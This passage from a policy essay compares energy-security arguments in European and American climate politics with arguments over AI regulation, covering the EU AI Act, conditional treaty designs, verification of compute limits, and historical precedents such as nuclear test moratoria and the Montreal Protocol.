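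| Wind and solar power in the EU | 20% of electricity in 2020 | 30%, just ahead of fossil fuels at 29% |
| Gas in the EU | Demand fell 18% between August 2022 and March 2023 | Gas-fired power rose 8% in a year |
| Europe's share of American LNG exports | 34% in 2021, 69% in 2022 | 68% from January to November |

The return to coal was temporary. EU greenhouse-gas emissions fell slightly even in 2022, when power stations burned more coal, and fell much faster in 2023. Germany still uses more coal than most of its neighbours, but in 2025 its wind and solar farms generated more power than fossil fuels for the first time, according to Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany*.

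The fall in gas demand is harder to credit to climate policy. The Commission says that joint action under REPowerEU played a central part. Baird Maritime's *Europe’s "green" ambitions face reality check as energy costs soar* puts the fall at roughly 20 percent, but points out that factories also shut down because they couldn't afford gas and power. Many governments subsidised energy bills, which gave people less reason to save energy. Gas-fired power rose in 2025 mostly because hydroelectric dams were short of water, so the rise doesn't show that Europe was returning to gas.

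Europe's reliance on American gas may last much longer than its return to coal did. A government can close a reserve coal plant when prices fall, but LNG contracts often run for 15 or 20 years, and the owners of a new terminal want to use it for decades. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* accepts temporary increases in coal burning but warns against lock-in from new LNG infrastructure. By 2025 the United States supplied nearly 60 percent of the EU's LNG. Ember says relying so heavily on one supplier weakens Europe's bargaining power.

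The security argument was only one reason for the boom in wind and solar power, since solar panels had been getting cheaper for years. Pakistan, which faced the same surge in LNG prices, also bought huge numbers of them. In Europe the urgency faded as the crisis eased. TaiyangNews' *Wind & Solar Generation Surpass Fossil Power In EU In 2025* reports that the EU installed 65.1 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, the first annual decline in installations since 2016. Electricity is the only part of Europe's energy use that has clearly become cleaner, according to AFP's *Fragile oil, gas dependency again exposed by new Mideast war* (2026). Fossil fuels still provide more than two-thirds of all the energy Europe uses, mostly for vehicles, heating and industry.

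### The fight over American gas exports

In the United States, the security argument favoured the gas industry. Asia had been the main market for American LNG, but in 2022 Europe took more than two-thirds of it. Exporters could say they were helping allies stand up to Russia.

Climate groups opposed the next round of natural gas export terminals. The campaign group 350.org counted 17 proposed projects and warned about leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. On January 26, 2024, President Joe Biden paused decisions on new exports to countries without an American free-trade agreement, which include the whole EU. His administration said the Energy Department's existing analyses did not "adequately account" for domestic energy costs or emissions (Rep. Huffman's office, *Biden administration to pause natural gas export approvals*, 2024).

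When Biden paused approvals of new LNG export projects, he answered the security claim partly by calling the climate crisis "the existential threat of our time" (Biden, 2024, *Statement from President Joe Biden on Decision to Pause Pending Approvals*). He made an exception for "unanticipated and immediate national security emergencies". Climate activists cheered, European buyers were worried, and Senator Joe Manchin promised an investigation. Gardner (2024), in *Biden pauses approval of new LNG export projects*, noted that the review could delay decisions until after the November election.

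The pause posed little immediate danger to Europe because it didn't affect terminals that already had approval. American LNG exports rose 26 percent in 2025 as some of those terminals opened, according to Enerdata's *The US reached 26% share of global LNG exports in 2025* (2026). A longer pause might have left Europe with less gas in the 2030s, but whether Europe will need it depends on how quickly it replaces its gas boilers and power plants.

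Republican-led states sued, and a federal judge blocked the pause that summer. The Trump administration reversed it in 2025 and resumed approvals, so the campaign won a delay but no lasting limit on exports. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects export capacity to nearly double between December 2025 and 2031.

American climate advocates had a harder case to make than European ones. Europe could become less dependent on Russia by using less gas, but if America exported less, its allies would have to find that gas elsewhere. The American advocates' best national-interest argument was that exports could raise gas prices at home, which is an ordinary consumer issue.

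### The same arguments in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. About a fifth of the world's LNG normally passes through the strait. European gas prices rose to around €60 per megawatt-hour by March 9, far below the 2022 peak of more than €300. Even so, *Trump's War on Iran Makes Europe Pay for Its Fossil Fuel Habit* (Álvarez and Uxó, 2026) puts the extra cost of Europe's fossil fuels at €62 billion in five months.

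Climate advocates already had a security argument for clean energy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there were "no price spikes for sunlight and no embargoes on the wind" (Chandrasekhar, Tandon and colleagues, 2026, *What does the Iran war mean for the energy transition*). A former director of a clean-technology investor had recently launched Catalyse Europe, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy on security grounds. In April the Commission called the energy transition a "security imperative" as well as a climate one.

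Spain's experience supports their case. Álvarez and Uxó say renewables there have cut the effect of gas prices on electricity prices by 75 percent. The Commission also found that countries with plenty of clean power and a flexible grid generally had cheaper electricity and suffered less from the crisis.

The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil and gas lobby, drew the opposite lesson. In a June speech, *Energy Security in a Volatile World*, its president credited American production with keeping oil below $100 a barrel for most of the crisis (Sommers 2026). He asked for more offshore leasing, pipelines and export facilities, and faster permits. A July presentation published by EPRINC (2026), an energy research foundation, noted that governments had responded with a record release of emergency oil, and it concluded that "the physical world runs on oil".

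That is true of a crisis lasting a few weeks, since nobody can replace a fleet of lorries in that time. It is much less relevant to what a country should build over the next ten years.

American production helped, as Sommers said, but it didn't protect American drivers. Petrol prices in the United States had risen 19 percent by early March because oil trades on a world market. Natural gas prices had risen only 11 percent. Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the country's limited export capacity, while the Wall Street Journal credited record production. If limited export capacity was the main reason, the new terminals that Sommers wants could expose American households to more of the next price shock.

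Some politicians used the crisis to attack climate policy. Germany's energy minister, Katherina Reiche, said that Europe had "overestimated sustainability" and "underestimated affordability". Commentators suggested easing carbon prices and the EU's carbon border charge, and Ireland kept its temporary cut in fuel duty. Blum (2026) reported in *Asia turns to U.S. oil and gas amid Iran war* that Asian buyers were seeking American fossil fuels.

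High gas prices also didn't guarantee a boom in clean energy. McDonnell (2026) reported in *Renewables to the rescue?* that shares in several large clean-energy companies plunged in the first week of the war. Energy shocks cause inflation, and central banks may respond by raising interest rates. Investors had reason to worry about this because wind and solar farms must borrow heavily before they generate any power. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar blamed high rates for the poor performance of renewable-energy companies after 2022.

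Clean energy also creates dependence on China, which makes most of the world's solar panels. Two Columbia University researchers warned that the war could "consolidate China's energy dominance". But The Brussels Times' *Conflict makes clean energy the obvious choice* points out that a country can use a wind turbine for decades but has to keep buying oil and gas. If China stopped selling solar panels, Europe couldn't easily build new solar farms, but the existing ones would keep working, whereas a halt in gas deliveries can cause shortages within weeks.

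### Can AI safety advocates use the argument?

European climate advocates could use the security argument themselves because the same equipment reduced both emissions and fuel imports. A heat pump that replaces a gas boiler does both, and it helps the country that installs it whatever other countries do. A government that acts alone may still pay more at first, but it doesn't make itself more vulnerable to a rival.

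Climate advocates could even use a race argument. In July 2026 the EU's energy commissioner warned that China was racing to become an "electro-state" while Europe's green transition stagnated, according to The Irish Times' *Cutting excise duties on petrol and diesel is the wrong approach* (2026). This argument supports climate policy because Europe would compete by building more clean technology, whereas in the AI race that Trump describes, the United States competes by building more of the technology that worries safety advocates.

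AI safety rules usually don't come with a substitute like the heat pump. If a company stops training a powerful model, the army and the economy don't automatically get a safer one that does the same work. Advocates can reply that safety research makes AI more reliable, and that generals want weapons that follow orders. But companies already have a commercial reason to sell reliable products, so advocates would have to show that a legal requirement achieves more than competition does.

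The closest climate example is the EU's carbon market, which makes companies pay for their emissions. The Commission says that without it Europe would now use 100 billion cubic metres more gas, nearly two-thirds of what it imported from Russia in 2021. The Commission has an interest in defending its own policy, and the plan doesn't show how the Commission reached the figure. Still, a rule that restrains domestic companies can plausibly make a country more secure. The carbon market could do this because companies had ways to use less gas.

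Some AI rules have a similar double benefit. A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft would keep dangerous systems away from criminals and stop China from copying American work. Developers might spend too little on this protection if left alone, because they wouldn't bear all of the harm to national security. Giving the government early access to models that are good at hacking also has a double benefit. In 2025, Senator Chris Murphy went further and argued that the United States needs AI regulation to beat China, Axios reported. His argument is plausible for rules against theft but much harder to defend for a cap on computing power that binds only American companies.

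The American gas fight is probably a better guide than REPowerEU for American AI safety advocates. The United States is a leading producer of both gas and AI, so officials tend to see more production as a source of strength. Europe depends on American AI, but that doesn't automatically help safety advocates there, as Mistral's lobbying over the AI Act showed.

Advocates who use a security argument also attract allies who care only about security. After 2022, some of the people who wanted to stop buying Russian gas were willing to burn coal or buy American LNG instead. Officials who worry mainly about Chinese spies may likewise support strict protection for a dangerous model but oppose telling the public what the model can do.

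## Can AI rules be written so that rivals gain nothing from them?

A country can write AI rules that give rivals little advantage, though each approach has a weakness. It can apply the rules to foreign companies that sell there, make the rules depend on the rival accepting the same limits, or suspend the rules if the rival gets too close to catching up. Governments have used all three designs in other fields. Limits on AI training are the hardest to design this way, because China would have to accept them and the United States would have to be able to check that China was complying.

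### Rules for everyone who sells

The EU's AI Act is the most important extraterritorial AI rule, and it reaches foreign sellers much as California's pork law does. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document their models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Article 55 adds safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. It also created the role of authorised representative, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A developer outside the EU must usually appoint one in the EU, which gives regulators someone within their jurisdiction.

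The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

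The European Commission calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks fail. It can make a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Enforcement may therefore be slow, but the Commission has been willing to confront an American company over AI. In January 2026 it used a different law to investigate X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

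California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can apply to Chinese developers too, at least on paper. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It doesn't exempt foreign companies. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

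In practice, Chinese developers may escape the rules because their models fall below the thresholds. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses to process a given piece of text) per token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Newer Chinese models may have used far more, and the Commission can also classify a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk. California has less leverage, because SB 53 gives it no power to take a model off the market, and its fines of up to $1 million per violation would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States.

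The EU's carbon border charge is a precedent for this design. European steelmakers pay for their emissions, so foreign steelmakers whose governments charge nothing could undercut them. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement and several other goods have owed a matching charge, which will be fully phased in in 2034. At a carbon price of €75 per tonne, an importer would then owe €150 for a tonne of steel whose production caused two tonnes of emissions, minus any carbon price the producer had already paid at home.

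That deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for emissions themselves, because otherwise the money goes to Europe. China extended its carbon market to steel, aluminium and cement in 2025, though it had planned to do so for years. But a foreign steelmaker can reduce what its European customers owe without cutting its emissions, by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise offer Europeans a tested model and sell an untested one at home.

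The EU also can't use market access to control a model that a Chinese company uses only for its own research, or one that the Chinese army runs, so this design can't stop a rival from gaining a military lead. Even in Europe, the AI Act exempts research before release and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A recall order couldn't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

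### Rules that bind both or neither

A rule that also binds the rival avoids the handicap of acting alone, but the rival has to accept it. Trade restrictions helped persuade countries to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

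A country that stayed out of the treaty to win business would lose many of its customers. It could end the trade ban by joining, or by showing that it already kept the treaty's limits. Every country eventually joined, but the ban wasn't the only reason. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

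The Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 countries had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. No particular country had to be among them. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it.

This clause was meant to prevent the test ban from binding some nuclear powers but not others, but it gave each of the 44 countries a veto. India objected to the clause and never signed the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The treaty now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, so it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

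The test-ban treaty has still done some good. Its signatories built most of a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons between 1997 and 2025. Countries can therefore start building verification systems before an agreement binds anyone.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US and China have not even agreed on what would trigger their planned incident channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chan suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

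The two governments are more used to reciprocal terms in trade. According to The Straits Times, they have set up a board to agree on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. But a tariff is easy to check, and either government can restore it quickly if the other cheats.

Researchers have drafted much more ambitious AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the four. The other three are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

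| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter controls above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |

DeepSeek's 2024 model would have broken the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, but none of the other limits. Their plan would also keep countries outside the agreement from buying advanced chips or renting them remotely, which is similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

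Rendall and colleagues describe other ideas, including an international agency to regulate superintelligence and a single international project to build it. They think joint safety research might succeed even if everything else fails, because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety research is harder when the methods also make AI more useful, because the rival would then gain commercially or militarily.

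### Rules with an off switch

A conditional rule can take effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability, lapse if a rival catches up, or return after someone breaks an agreement. The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 are simple examples, because developers have no frontier duties until they train a large enough model. Both thresholds are measured in computing power, a rough substitute for what a model can do.

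A 1936 naval treaty provides a precedent for a rule that lapses. The United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to join, so an "escalator" clause let the three countries exceed the limit if an outsider did. When Japan wouldn't say what it was building, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. Japan was secretly building the Yamato, which was much larger still. The clause let the three countries build larger ships in response, but it did not stop the race.

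Conversely, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends couldn't block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, which made them harder to enforce.

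Congress could combine these ideas in a law on testing. An illustrative clause might read:

> Once an American model can carry out AI research without human help, no frontier developer may start training a larger model until an independent laboratory has tested its latest model. This requirement lapses for 180 days if an expert panel finds that the American lead over China is shorter than three months. It then returns unless the panel makes a new finding.

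Suppose the United States leads by seven months, the tests delay American developers by two months a year, and China doesn't slow down. The lead falls to five months after one year and three after two. It would disappear after three and a half years without the escape clause, but the clause stops testing soon after the lead drops below three months, so the United States loses little more than four months. If the panel takes six months to notice the drop, the country loses about one more month.

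The clause addresses the handicap objection by limiting the disadvantage of acting alone. It won't satisfy people who think even a few months could decide who dominates the world. They could ask for a higher cut-off, but a seven-month cut-off would stop testing almost as soon as it began.

Both countries could also exploit the clause. An American developer that wanted to avoid testing could exaggerate China's progress, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles, or keep its own best model secret to make the American lead look smaller. China would have an incentive to hide its best models, which could keep American developers under the testing rule after China had caught up.

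A conditional rule works best when both sides can observe the condition. The panel could reduce the first danger by inspecting unreleased American models and publishing its reasons, but it has no such access in China. It could treat Chinese secrecy as a sign of progress, as the naval powers did with Japan, but Chinese developers already keep so much secret that the testing rule might never apply.

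### What inspectors can check now

Verifying a limit on training would mean tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure that known ones aren't doing banned work. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, though China would also have to let them into its own chip factories.

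Counting the chips already in use is harder. The research group Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others but would still miss perhaps a million.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

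A high limit on the number of operations used to train a model is much easier to verify than a low one, because breaking it takes more chips or more time. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would pass a limit of 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. But better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, so a fixed limit would allow more dangerous models every year.

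Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with constant checks for deception, aren't yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking each chip's unique identifier and comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A large difference could reveal undeclared chips.

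Developers could also report their training runs, and inspectors could rerun parts of them to see whether the results match. It is harder to prove that a developer reported every run. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need much faster connections than answering users' questions does.

A developer might still disguise banned work as permitted work, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and monitoring known chips can't reveal research in a small secret data centre. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance any other way, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off. A shutdown is simple to verify, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it would also end the income from running existing models, making restraint much more expensive.

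Two countries could probably verify a cap on the largest training runs with methods that mostly exist, if both admitted inspectors, but they couldn't yet verify a ban on dangerous research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either would do if it caught the other cheating.

### Excuses, vetoes and chips

Politicians who don't want a rule can use its conditions as an excuse to block it. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol limited only rich countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified it. Some senators sincerely wanted China to act too, but a senator who wanted no treaty at all could vote the same way. Legislators can make such excuses harder by putting a rule into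 force first and suspending it only if a stated event occurs, so that the burden falls on the people who want to stop it. A deadline for negotiations also helps, because it forces a decision if the rival hasn't joined by then.

Reciprocity can also give the rival a veto. If American developers have to publish safety plans only after Chinese ones do, Beijing decides whether Americans see those plans. Congress can avoid this by requiring reciprocity only for burdensome rules, such as limits on training, and adopting disclosure and incident reporting unilaterally. The veto is much harder to avoid for training limits, because a US–China agreement can't start without China, whereas the Montreal Protocol could start without some countries.

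Export controls cause the sharpest disagreement. Amodei thinks they gain time, and his Chinese critics call them containment. Both may be right, since controls can delay Chinese developers and also make Beijing less willing to sign any agreement.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban suggests a way to reduce this conflict, because a country could escape the ban by accepting the protocol's limits. The United States could offer China advanced chips in stages, for use only in data centres that inspectors can visit, and stop deliveries if China refused a visit. The export controls would then give China a reason to cooperate, much as American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a reason to negotiate in the 1980s.

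The offer would carry risks for both countries. The United States couldn't get delivered chips back, so it would want inspectors in place first. China would have to trust American hardware, but in 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Beijing might prefer its own chips, even if they are worse. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

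## Do victories won in one country last?

A victory in one country can last for decades if the country has little use for what it gives up, or if its companies want foreign rivals to face the same rule. Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons survived massive Soviet cheating. The first restraints on AI have been less durable. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Colorado and the EU changed their AI laws before the main duties took effect.

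| Restraint | What rivals did | What happened to it | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 | Ended in 1961 | Main American reason for resuming |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Still in place | Small, because the US had nuclear weapons |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Britain, France and the Soviet Union built theirs | Programme never revived | A leading argument of the losing side |
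| CFC spray cans, 1978 | Most countries did less until 1987 | Still in place | Led industry to want international limits |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1992 | Russia and China stopped their large tests | Still in place, but in doubt since 2025 | Trump's stated reason for new tests |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | China set rules for public chatbots but no comparable limit on training | Revoked in January 2025 | One of several reasons |
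| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Competitors kept training | Dropped in February 2026 | Written into the new policy |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | Most states passed nothing similar | Rewritten in May 2026 | One of several reasons |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | The US adopted no equivalent | Postponed in July 2026 | One of several reasons |

### Two halts to nuclear testing

At the end of March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States needed more tests to stay ahead. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). All three countries hurried through last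 tests before talks on a permanent ban began on October 31.

The talks stalled over inspections. American negotiators at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and later would have accepted fewer than 10, but the Soviets never offered more than three. New American data also seemed to show, wrongly, that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival that refuses inspections may therefore be hiding weakness, although Americans at the time had reason to suspect that the Soviets were hiding tests.

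On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere, partly because he tried diplomacy first.

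Supporters of the race argument can fairly cite this case. The Soviet Union broke the agreement at a time of its choosing and got a head start of several months in atmospheric testing. But the moratorium hadn't let it overtake the United States, which was still well ahead in long-range missiles. The moratorium might not have lasted even if the Soviets had kept to it, because the Pentagon was pressing for new tests and a Gallup poll that July had found that Americans favoured them by two to one.

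The 1963 treaty replaced it with a narrower restraint, banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, all of which each side could detect without inspectors. That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States could "achieve or maintain superiority" only by testing in every environment. They accepted the treaty once the White House agreed to keep testing underground and to improve monitoring. The treaty is still in force, and it ended fallout from the superpowers' tests, but it also made underground tests routine and so did little to slow the development of new weapons.

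In 1992 Congress stopped the underground tests too. The law it passed would ban American tests permanently after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India did so in 1998, which lifted the ban, but successive presidents still chose not to test. They could do without tests because the weapons laboratories had been checking the arsenal since 1993 through a programme called stockpile stewardship. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the programme, which relies on computer simulation and on experiments that don't cause a nuclear chain reaction.

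The moratorium on nuclear testing also protects an American lead. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, Russia 715 and China only 45, according to the Hoover Institution, so China has the most to learn from new ones. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if America resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. This reverses the race argument, because here the country that is ahead gains from a halt that everyone observes.

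Trump took the opposite view on October 29, 2025, when he wrote that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the tests would be "noncritical explosions", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025). Preparing a contained underground nuclear test in Nevada would take at least 36 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025).

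Sources disagree about whether rivals are testing at all. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, wrote in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks* that neither Russia nor China had carried out nuclear explosive tests since the 1990s. For years, American government reports have raised the possibility of very small tests, which sensors can easily miss. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to learn how to detect such tests (NNSA, 2026). It used a large cavity about 300 metres down because a cavity muffles the shock waves that reveal a test. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported afterwards that Washington still hadn't said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

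The moratorium has so far survived a president who questioned it for competitive reasons. The long time needed to prepare a nuclear test helps, and so does local opinion. Nevada's legislature voted unanimously in May 2025 to support the moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association. But that October, the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the global moratorium.

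### Biological weapons and supersonic airliners

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for any other country. According to a State Department history, the announcement was meant to prepare the way for two treaties, the 1925 Geneva Protocol and a new convention banning biological weapons. The Senate approved neither during Nixon's first term, but the United States destroyed its stocks anyway, and it joined both treaties in 1975.

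The Soviet Union signed the convention too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. The convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme sooner.

No American president responded to Soviet cheating by making biological weapons again. Such weapons are unpredictable, and the United States could already threaten any attacker with nuclear weapons, so a new stockpile would not have offset any advantage the Soviets gained. Nixon's advisers had also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

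The American renunciation of biological weapons lasted, but it didn't protect Americans from Soviet ones. It may have helped Soviet officials to cheat, because they knew a rival that had destroyed its stocks was less likely to be ahead. But keeping the American programme would hardly have stopped the Soviet one, which had started decades earlier.

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner, which Boeing was going to build, had an easier task because the government was paying most of its development cost. In March 1971 Congress narrowly voted to stop the funding. Supporters warned that the country would lose sales and jobs to the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere.

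Supporters of an American supersonic airliner were right that the country's rivals wouldn't stop, but winning the race was worth very little. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, though only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways or Air France. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

The United States also restrained its rivals when it banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. The ban closed routes across the country to Concorde as well as to any American aircraft. High fuel prices would have hurt Concorde anyway, but the ban made it harder to sell. The ban had been in force for more than fifty years when President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025, partly to restore American leadership in high-speed aircraft.

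AI is a harder case than biological weapons or supersonic airliners. Generals want it, companies already sell it to hundreds of millions of people, and it may be far more useful to the winner than either of those technologies was. The two earlier cases are most relevant to uses of AI that a country could do without, such as chatbots that pretend to be children's friends.

### How a ban on spray cans led to a treaty

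In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals later covered by the Montreal Protocol. Sprays had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada and some Nordic countries restricted them too, but most of Europe did much less.

The ban cost American manufacturers little, because they could switch to cheaper propellants or pump sprays. But the companies that made CFCs still sold them for use in refrigerators, air conditioning and foam, and for cleaning electronics, and they feared that the government would restrict those uses next. In 1980 they and their customers formed a lobby that opposed further unilateral rules. It used a version of the handicap argument, saying that American companies would lose business while foreign ones went on damaging the ozone layer.

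In 1986 the same lobby and DuPont, the largest American producer, came out in favour of international limits. Scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and DuPont had reason to think it could sell substitutes. Environmentalists were also suing the government for more regulation, so the companies expected tighter American rules whatever happened abroad and wanted foreign competitors to face them too.

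The industry's change of position helped American negotiators get the Montreal Protocol in 1987. This is the best example here of a victory in one country spreading to others, but it happened because the companies believed they couldn't get the domestic rules repealed. An AI company that expects Congress to override state laws has less reason to ask for a treaty.

The spray-can ban did not protect the ozone layer by itself. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in other products had offset much of the reduction from spray cans. The law was never in danger, but it achieved its purpose only after most of the world had adopted stricter rules.

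### The AI restraints that gave way

Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, in a document that also cancelled dozens of other Biden policies. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, objecting that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. David Sacks later justified the repeal by pointing to DeepSeek, but competition was one reason among several, and fear of DeepSeek's new model can't have been the original one.

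Anthropic's promise more clearly ended because of competition. In 2023 the company pledged to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy resembles a rule that lapses when a lead becomes too small, but Anthropic presumably judges its own lead and has a financial interest in the result.

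Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it would have faced the same problem even if China had no AI industry. A domestic law that applied to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike could largely solve it.

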